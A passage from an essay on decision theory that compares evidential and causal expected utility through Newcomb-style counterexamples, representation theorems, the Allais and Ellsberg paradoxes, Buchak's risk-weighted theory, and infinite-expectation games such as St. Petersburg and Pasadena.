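Two-boxing avoids these difficulties because it is better at every value of x. Nothing you learn about your own choice can reverse the ranking, whereas the gunman's best act depends on how likely he thinks the lesion is. Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, argues that Egan's cases don't refute causal decision theory unless the familiar Newcomb problems already do. But a two-boxer can still worry about the gunman, since the dominance argument gives the gunman no reason to shoot.

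### Counterexamples to causal dominance

The second objection is to dominance itself. Spencer and Wells say that one act causally dominates another if it gives a better outcome in each of a set of states the agent knows she can't influence. This definition avoids the mistake in the extortionist's case, and most two-boxers rely on causal dominance. Spencer and Wells are two-boxers too, but they think it is sometimes rational to choose a causally dominated act.

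In their main example, you can press a white or a black button, with either hand, and you get the contents of the matching box. A predictor has put $100 in the box she expected you not to choose and nothing in the other. You get an extra $5 for using your right hand. But she has scanned only half your brain, and she is 90% reliable about right-handed presses but only 50% reliable about left-handed ones.

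Pressing either button with your right hand gets you $5 more than pressing it with your left, and you can't change what is in the boxes. So each right-handed press causally dominates the left-handed press of the same button. But people who use their right hands find the $100 only one time in ten and average $15, while people who use their left hands average $50. Spencer and Wells conclude that you should use your left hand.

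This sounds like the argument from riches, which they reject in Newcomb's problem because one-boxers usually have better opportunities. They reply that everyone facing the buttons is in a room containing $105, so the difference in winnings must come from how people choose. A one-boxer could answer that the location of the money matters too. Right-handers usually press the button for an empty box, and given where the $100 is, they would always have done worse by pressing that button with the other hand.

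Spencer and Wells's other reply is about what can guide a choice. They hold that you must maximize causal expected utility only when you can know of some act that it is best, and could still know this supposing you choose it. Newcomb's problem meets this condition, since you can know both that you will two-box and that two-boxing has the higher causal expected utility. With the buttons, however, once you are confident of pressing white with your right hand, you should expect the money to be in the black box, so you no longer think you are choosing the best act.

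Spencer and Wells then argue for two-boxing without assuming that causally dominated acts are always irrational. Their argument uses an act's actual value, which is the value of what would in fact result from it. Usually you can't aim at the highest actual value. Suppose a middle box contains $9, and one of the two boxes beside it contains $10 and the other nothing, but you don't know which. You should take the $9, although you know that another box contains more. But in Newcomb's problem you know that two-boxing has the higher actual value, even if you don't know what that value is, and you would still know this on the supposition that you two-box. They think that when you have this kind of stable knowledge, you are rationally required to act on it.

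To resist the argument, a one-boxer has to deny that the best act, in light of all the facts, is the one that would actually get you the most. Ahmed suggested an alternative that holds fixed only those facts for which your choice is no evidence. The reply to him uses another predictor case, in which you can take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. If the predictor expected you to take one of the boxes, it put $100 in the other. If it expected you to take the envelope, it put $50 in each box. Suppose box A contains the $100. It seems obvious that taking A would then be best in light of all the facts, but on Ahmed's proposal taking the envelope would be best.

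This is a strong argument for two-boxing, though a committed one-boxer may not accept that the facts about the closed box should guide her when she can't see them. A causal theorist who relies on it can also no longer say that rational people always maximize causal expected utility. Even giving up that claim may not be enough to defend two-boxing. *Causal Decision Theory* reports that Spencer and Rhys Borchert argued in a 2024 paper that solutions to unstable problems like these are hard to reconcile with taking both boxes.

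## When the two definitions agree, and what follows for the other objections

Briggs's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two conditions that together guarantee that evidential and causal expected utility are equal:

P(s) = P(s | A), for every act A and state s

f_{A,s}(o) = P(o | A and s), for every outcome o, act A and state s.

The condition on states means that your choice is no evidence about which state holds. The condition on outcomes means that f, the function in Savage's formula, gives each outcome the probability you would give it on learning both the act and the state. The proof takes one line. By the laws of probability,

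P(o | A) = Σ P(s | A) · P(o | A and s) = Σ P(s) · f_{A,s}(o),

where the second equals sign uses both conditions. Jeffrey's P_A(o) is on the left and Savage's is on the right.

Newcomb's problem meets the condition on outcomes, because your choice and the contents of the closed box together determine what you get. But it violates the condition on states. If the predictor was equally likely to predict either choice, the $1 million is 50% likely to be in the box before you take your choice into account, but 90% likely given that you one-box.

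The condition on outcomes matters only when an act and a state don't together determine the outcome. For example, a gambler might be certain that a coin is fair, but take her own urge to bet on heads as a sign that it will land heads, and so give heads a probability of 0.6. The coin's being fair is the only state she considers possible, so her choice can't be evidence about the state. Yet a $100 even-odds bet on heads has a causal expected value of zero and an evidential expected value of $20.

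Whether the conditions hold depends on how one divides up the states. With even odds on the prediction, the predictor is 90% likely to be right whichever act you choose, so the states "the prediction is correct" and "the prediction is incorrect" are probabilistically independent of the acts. Savage's formula gave the same figures as Jeffrey's for those states because the two formulas must agree when the states are independent in this way. A causal theorist therefore can't pick out the right states by checking for this independence.

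### Deriving probabilities from preferences

Savage and Jeffrey also rely on different representation theorems. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the earliest of the three that Briggs describes. Their 1944 theorem is about preferences among lotteries whose probabilities are given in advance. Savage derives the probabilities from the preferences. He separates acts, which a person chooses, from events, which are sets of states and don't depend on her choice. She thinks one event more likely than another if she would rather have a prize depend on it. If her preferences obey Savage's axioms, exactly one probability function fits them, and her utilities are fixed apart from the choice of a zero and a unit.

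To get this result, Savage has to assume that people have preferences about acts nobody could perform. For every outcome there must be a constant act, which produces that outcome in every state. Duncan Luce and Patrick Suppes found this implausible. If the outcome is total bliss for everyone, the constant act has to produce it even in a state where a meteor has wiped out the human race. Luce and David Krantz later weakened the assumptions, but Joyce argues that even the weaker version requires too many acts.

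The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015, last revised August 2025) explains why the trouble is hard to remove. Savage's theory requires each outcome to be equally good in every state. Lemonade is better on a hot day, so "I drink lemonade" is too vague to be an outcome and must be replaced with something like "I drink lemonade in hot weather". But then some act has to result in that outcome even in states where the weather is cold.

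Jeffrey avoids these acts by using a theorem by the mathematician Ethan Bolker, in which preferences, utilities and probabilities all apply to a single domain of propositions. The drawback is that the preferences no longer determine the probabilities. Suppose a woman's preferences fit a probability of 0.4 for sun tomorrow, with utility 3, and 0.6 for rain, with utility −2, and that she considers nothing better than the sun or worse than the rain. By Bolker's result, the same preferences also fit a probability of 0.64 for sun, with utility 2.25, and 0.36 for rain, with utility −4. Her ranking of all propositions is the same under both descriptions, but she considers rain more likely than sun only under the first.

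This is a serious defect for anyone who thinks, as many economists have, that preferences are the only evidence of what a person believes. Joyce thinks we should expect it, since reasonable conditions on preferences shouldn't be enough to reveal someone's exact beliefs. He adds a second basic relation, "more likely than", with its own axioms. Together with the preferences, this relation yields a single probability function and utilities as definite as Savage's.

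None of this settles how many boxes to take. A one-boxer can satisfy Bolker's axioms and a two-boxer can satisfy Savage's, so a theorem supports one choice over the other only if we already have a reason to accept its axioms. Savage's Independence axiom, also known as the sure-thing principle, is the most disputed.

### Independence and the Allais paradox

According to the Independence axiom, if two acts have the same outcomes when an event does not occur, your preference between them should depend only on their outcomes when it does. Savage's definition of expected utility entails the axiom, because the shared outcomes add the same amount to both acts' expected utilities. Jeffrey's definition entails it only if the states are independent of the acts. Otherwise, a good shared outcome may be more likely given one act than the other.

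A variant of Newcomb's problem shows how this can happen. Suppose the open box pays its $1,000 only if the closed box is empty, so that both acts pay $1 million if the closed box is full. With even odds on the prediction, one-boxing has an evidential expected value of $900,000, and two-boxing has 0.1 × $1,000,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $100,900. If a worthless token replaces the $1 million, one-boxing is worth nothing and two-boxing is worth 0.9 × $1,000 = $900. The evidential theorist's preference reverses, although only the acts' shared outcome has changed. The causal theorist prefers two boxes in both versions.

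*Decision Theory* treats the sure-thing principle as reasonable only if the states are probabilistically independent of the acts. A causal theorist would require only that the acts not influence the states, and so would apply the principle to the variant above. Savage wants to learn a person's beliefs from her preferences, but on either view he can't reasonably ask her to obey the principle until he knows which states she believes to be independent of her acts.

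The most famous objection to Independence comes from the economist Maurice Allais. Someone draws a ticket at random from a hundred, and you choose first between lotteries A and B, then, as a separate problem, between C and D:

| Lottery | Tickets 1–10 | Ticket 11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| B | $500 million | $0 | $100 million |
| C | $100 million | $100 million | $0 |
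| D | $500 million | $0 | $0 |

Many people prefer A to B because they don't want to risk a certain fortune, and prefer D to C because a 10% chance of $500 million seems better than an 11% chance of $100 million. But A and B both pay $100 million on tickets 12–100, and replacing that prize with nothing turns A into C and B into D. (The Spring 2017 text mislabels the pairs, with A and C turning into B and D.) By Independence, anyone who prefers A to B should prefer C to D.

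Switching definitions doesn't help, since the draw is random, and neither does any choice of utilities. If $0 has utility zero, then

EU(A) − EU(B) = 0.11 · U($100 million) − 0.10 · U($500 million) = EU(C) − EU(D).

You can prefer A to B only if $100 million has more than ten-elevenths of the utility of $500 million for you, and D to C only if it has less.

Savage and Howard Raiffa concluded that the Allais preferences are irrational. Others, such as Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, describe the outcomes more finely. They count disappointment as part of an outcome, so winning nothing in B, where you were almost sure of a fortune, can be worse than winning nothing in D. John Broome worried that one could excuse any preferences by redescribing the outcomes. He proposed that two outcomes should count as different only if the difference justifies preferring one to the other.

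The philosopher Lara Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, defends the Allais preferences without redescribing anything. On her theory, you start with the utility of an act's worst outcome and add each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. If the weight is just the probability, the result is expected utility. Her cautious character Rhoda squares the probability, so that improvements count for less when they are uncertain. If Rhoda values $100 million at 1 and $500 million at 2, then B, for example, is worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901 to her:

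| Lottery | Expected utility | Rhoda's risk-weighted value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1.09 | 0.9901 |
| C | 0.11 | 0.0121 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.02 |

Rhoda has the Allais preferences, but she still has to choose between the evidential and causal definitions, like anyone else, because she needs to know which probabilities to square. In Newcomb's problem, if each dollar is worth the same to her, squaring the evidential probabilities makes one-boxing worth $810,000 and two-boxing worth $11,000. If she squares the causal probability x instead, one-boxing is worth x² × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more.

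### Does violating Independence lead to dominated plans?

Briggs disputed Buchak's view in a 2015 paper, *Costs of Abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle*. According to Buchak, Briggs's main argument is that people like Rhoda can end up following one plan when another would have been better for them in every state.

Suppose that before Rhoda chooses between lotteries A and B, someone offers her a small bonus for finding out whether the ticket is one of the first eleven. If it isn't, both lotteries pay $100 million and she is indifferent between them. If it is, A is worth 1 to her, while B gives her a ten-in-eleven chance of $500 million, which she values at (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65. She would then choose B, so she foresees that accepting the offer amounts to getting B plus the bonus. If the bonus is too small to make up the difference between B's value of 0.9901 and A's value of 1, she turns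 it down and takes A. Yet she would have been better off, whichever ticket came up, if she had accepted the bonus and then taken A regardless of what she learned.

Buchak agrees that it is irrational to choose a plan when a better one in this sense is available, but she replies that whether it is available depends on what a person is. On one view, Rhoda is a series of selves who each decide only for the present. Her earlier self can predict what her later self will do, and can offer incentives or remove options, but can't make the later choice, so the better plan isn't available to anyone. The two selves are like two players in a game who each do the best they can and still end up with a result when both would prefer another.

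On the other view, Rhoda is a single agent who can adopt a plan and keep to it, so she accepts the bonus and takes A, and nothing has gone wrong. Briggs objects that the better plan is available even to a Rhoda who decides one step at a time, since she can perform each of its steps. Buchak answers that the reasons for treating your later choices as fixed are also reasons to deny that you can now choose the whole plan. She concedes that her theory can't be combined with both this way of predicting one's later choices and the claim that norms of rationality apply to a person over time.

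Buchak's reply is consistent on either view, but a Rhoda who decides one step at a time still gives up money to stay ignorant.

People who maximize expected utility are supposed to be safe from this. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that they will always seek free evidence that may bear on their decision. But his result fails for an evidential theorist in Newcomb's problem. Suppose someone offers her a bonus to look inside the closed box before she chooses, and the predictor is still 90% reliable about people who look. Once she has looked, she will take both boxes, so looking is worth $101,000 plus the bonus. Not looking is worth $900,000, so she refuses. Yet whatever the box contains, she would end up richer if she took the bonus, looked, and one-boxed than if she refused and one-boxed. A causal theorist takes the bonus, since she will two-box either way.

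The evidential theorist can answer as Buchak does, by denying that the better plan is available or by resolving to follow it. But following the plan may require her to take only a box she can see is empty.

### The other counterexamples

Briggs groups Daniel Ellsberg's paradox with Allais's example as a challenge to the claim that maximizing expected utility is necessary for rationality. In Ellsberg's paradox, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are white or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet $100 on red than on white, but would rather bet on "white or yellow" than on "red or yellow". An expected utility maximizer could have the first preference only if the probability of white is below one-third, and the second only if it is above one-third. The probability of yellow can be anything from 0 to 2/3 (the Spring 2017 text gives the upper limit as 1/3), and it cancels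 out of the second comparison because both bets win on yellow.

The choice of definition doesn't matter in Ellsberg's example, because nothing in it links the urn to the bet. It could matter if someone suspected that the bookmaker had foreseen her bet and filled the urn to spite her. She would then take a bet on white as evidence that there were few white balls, and she could have Ellsberg's preferences while still maximizing evidential expected utility. But people have these preferences without any such suspicion.

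Two more challenges to necessity concern the ordering of preferences. Warren Quinn's self-torturer wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000, and gets $10,000 each time he turns it up by one. He can't feel the difference between neighboring settings, so he prefers each step up, but he would rather be at 0 than in agony at 1,000. Jane, an electrician, has no preference between becoming a singer and becoming an astronaut. She isn't indifferent either, since an extra $100 for singing wouldn't make her prefer it. Both definitions give every option a single number. Any two numbers can be compared, and their order is never circular, so neither definition fits these people. Jane's case is milder because she could become an expected utility maximizer by filling in her missing preferences, whereas the self-torturer would have to give up some of his.

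Brian Skyrms's dart example challenges the claim that maximizing expected utility is sufficient for rationality. You will lose $100 if a point-sized dart hits the exact center of a board, and otherwise nothing happens. The probability of a hit is zero, so accepting this deal has the same expected utility as refusing it, on either definition, and the theory permits you to accept. Accepting seems irrational, since you could lose and can't gain. Savage's formula always assigns higher expected utility to an act that is better in every state, but here refusing is better in only one state, which has probability zero. Skyrms would reserve probability zero for impossibilities. Kenny Easwaran would let considerations like the possible loss here break ties in expected utility.

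The St. Petersburg game challenges both necessity and sufficiency. You toss a coin until it lands tails, and win $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and $2^n on the nth. (The general formula in the Spring 2017 text, 2^(n−1), doesn't match the prizes it lists.) If each dollar has the same utility, every length of the game adds 1 to the expected utility, so the expected utility is infinite. The theory therefore requires you to prefer even the slimmest chance of playing to any finite sum.

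In the Pasadena game, the prizes alternate between gains and losses: you win $2, lose $2, win $8/3, lose $4, and so on. The expected utility is 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …, which adds up to about 69 cents in that order but can add up to any amount if you reorder the terms. So the game has no definite expected utility. Neither does the Altadena game, though it is obviously better because it pays a dollar more in every case.

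Coin tosses don't depend on whether you play, so the causal and evidential definitions agree here, and neither ranks Altadena above Pasadena. The causal theorist may find this more awkward, because agreement with dominance is a main attraction of her definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's 2022 entry on rivals to expected utility describes Mark Colyvan's remedy, which is to compare two acts state by state and average the differences. Altadena then comes out a dollar better than Pasadena. The same method gives two-boxing its $1,000 advantage in Newcomb's problem.

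### Where other entries put Newcomb's problem

The 2022 entry divides expected utility theory into a utility function, a probability function and a rule for combining them, and treats each of the four main challenges to the theory as a rejection of one or more of these parts. Most of Briggs's counterexamples fit this scheme. The St. Petersburg and Pasadena games and incomplete preferences like Jane's cast doubt on ordinary real-valued utilities. Ellsberg's urn casts doubt on precise probabilities, and Allais's lotteries cast doubt on the rule of averaging. Newcomb's problem doesn't fit, because a one-boxer and a two-boxer can both have precise utilities and probabilities and take averages, but disagree about which probabilities to use in the average.

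*Decision Theory* classifies Newcomb's problem differently. It introduces the challenges to expected utility theory by listing "causal anomalies" and the development of causal decision theory as a major omission, and leaves them to a separate entry. It thus counts causal decision theory among the alternatives that criticism of expected utility theory has inspired, whereas Briggs treats it as a version of the theory. The difference is partly verbal, since someone who identifies expected utility theory with Jeffrey's formula will naturally count Newcomb's problem as an objection to it.
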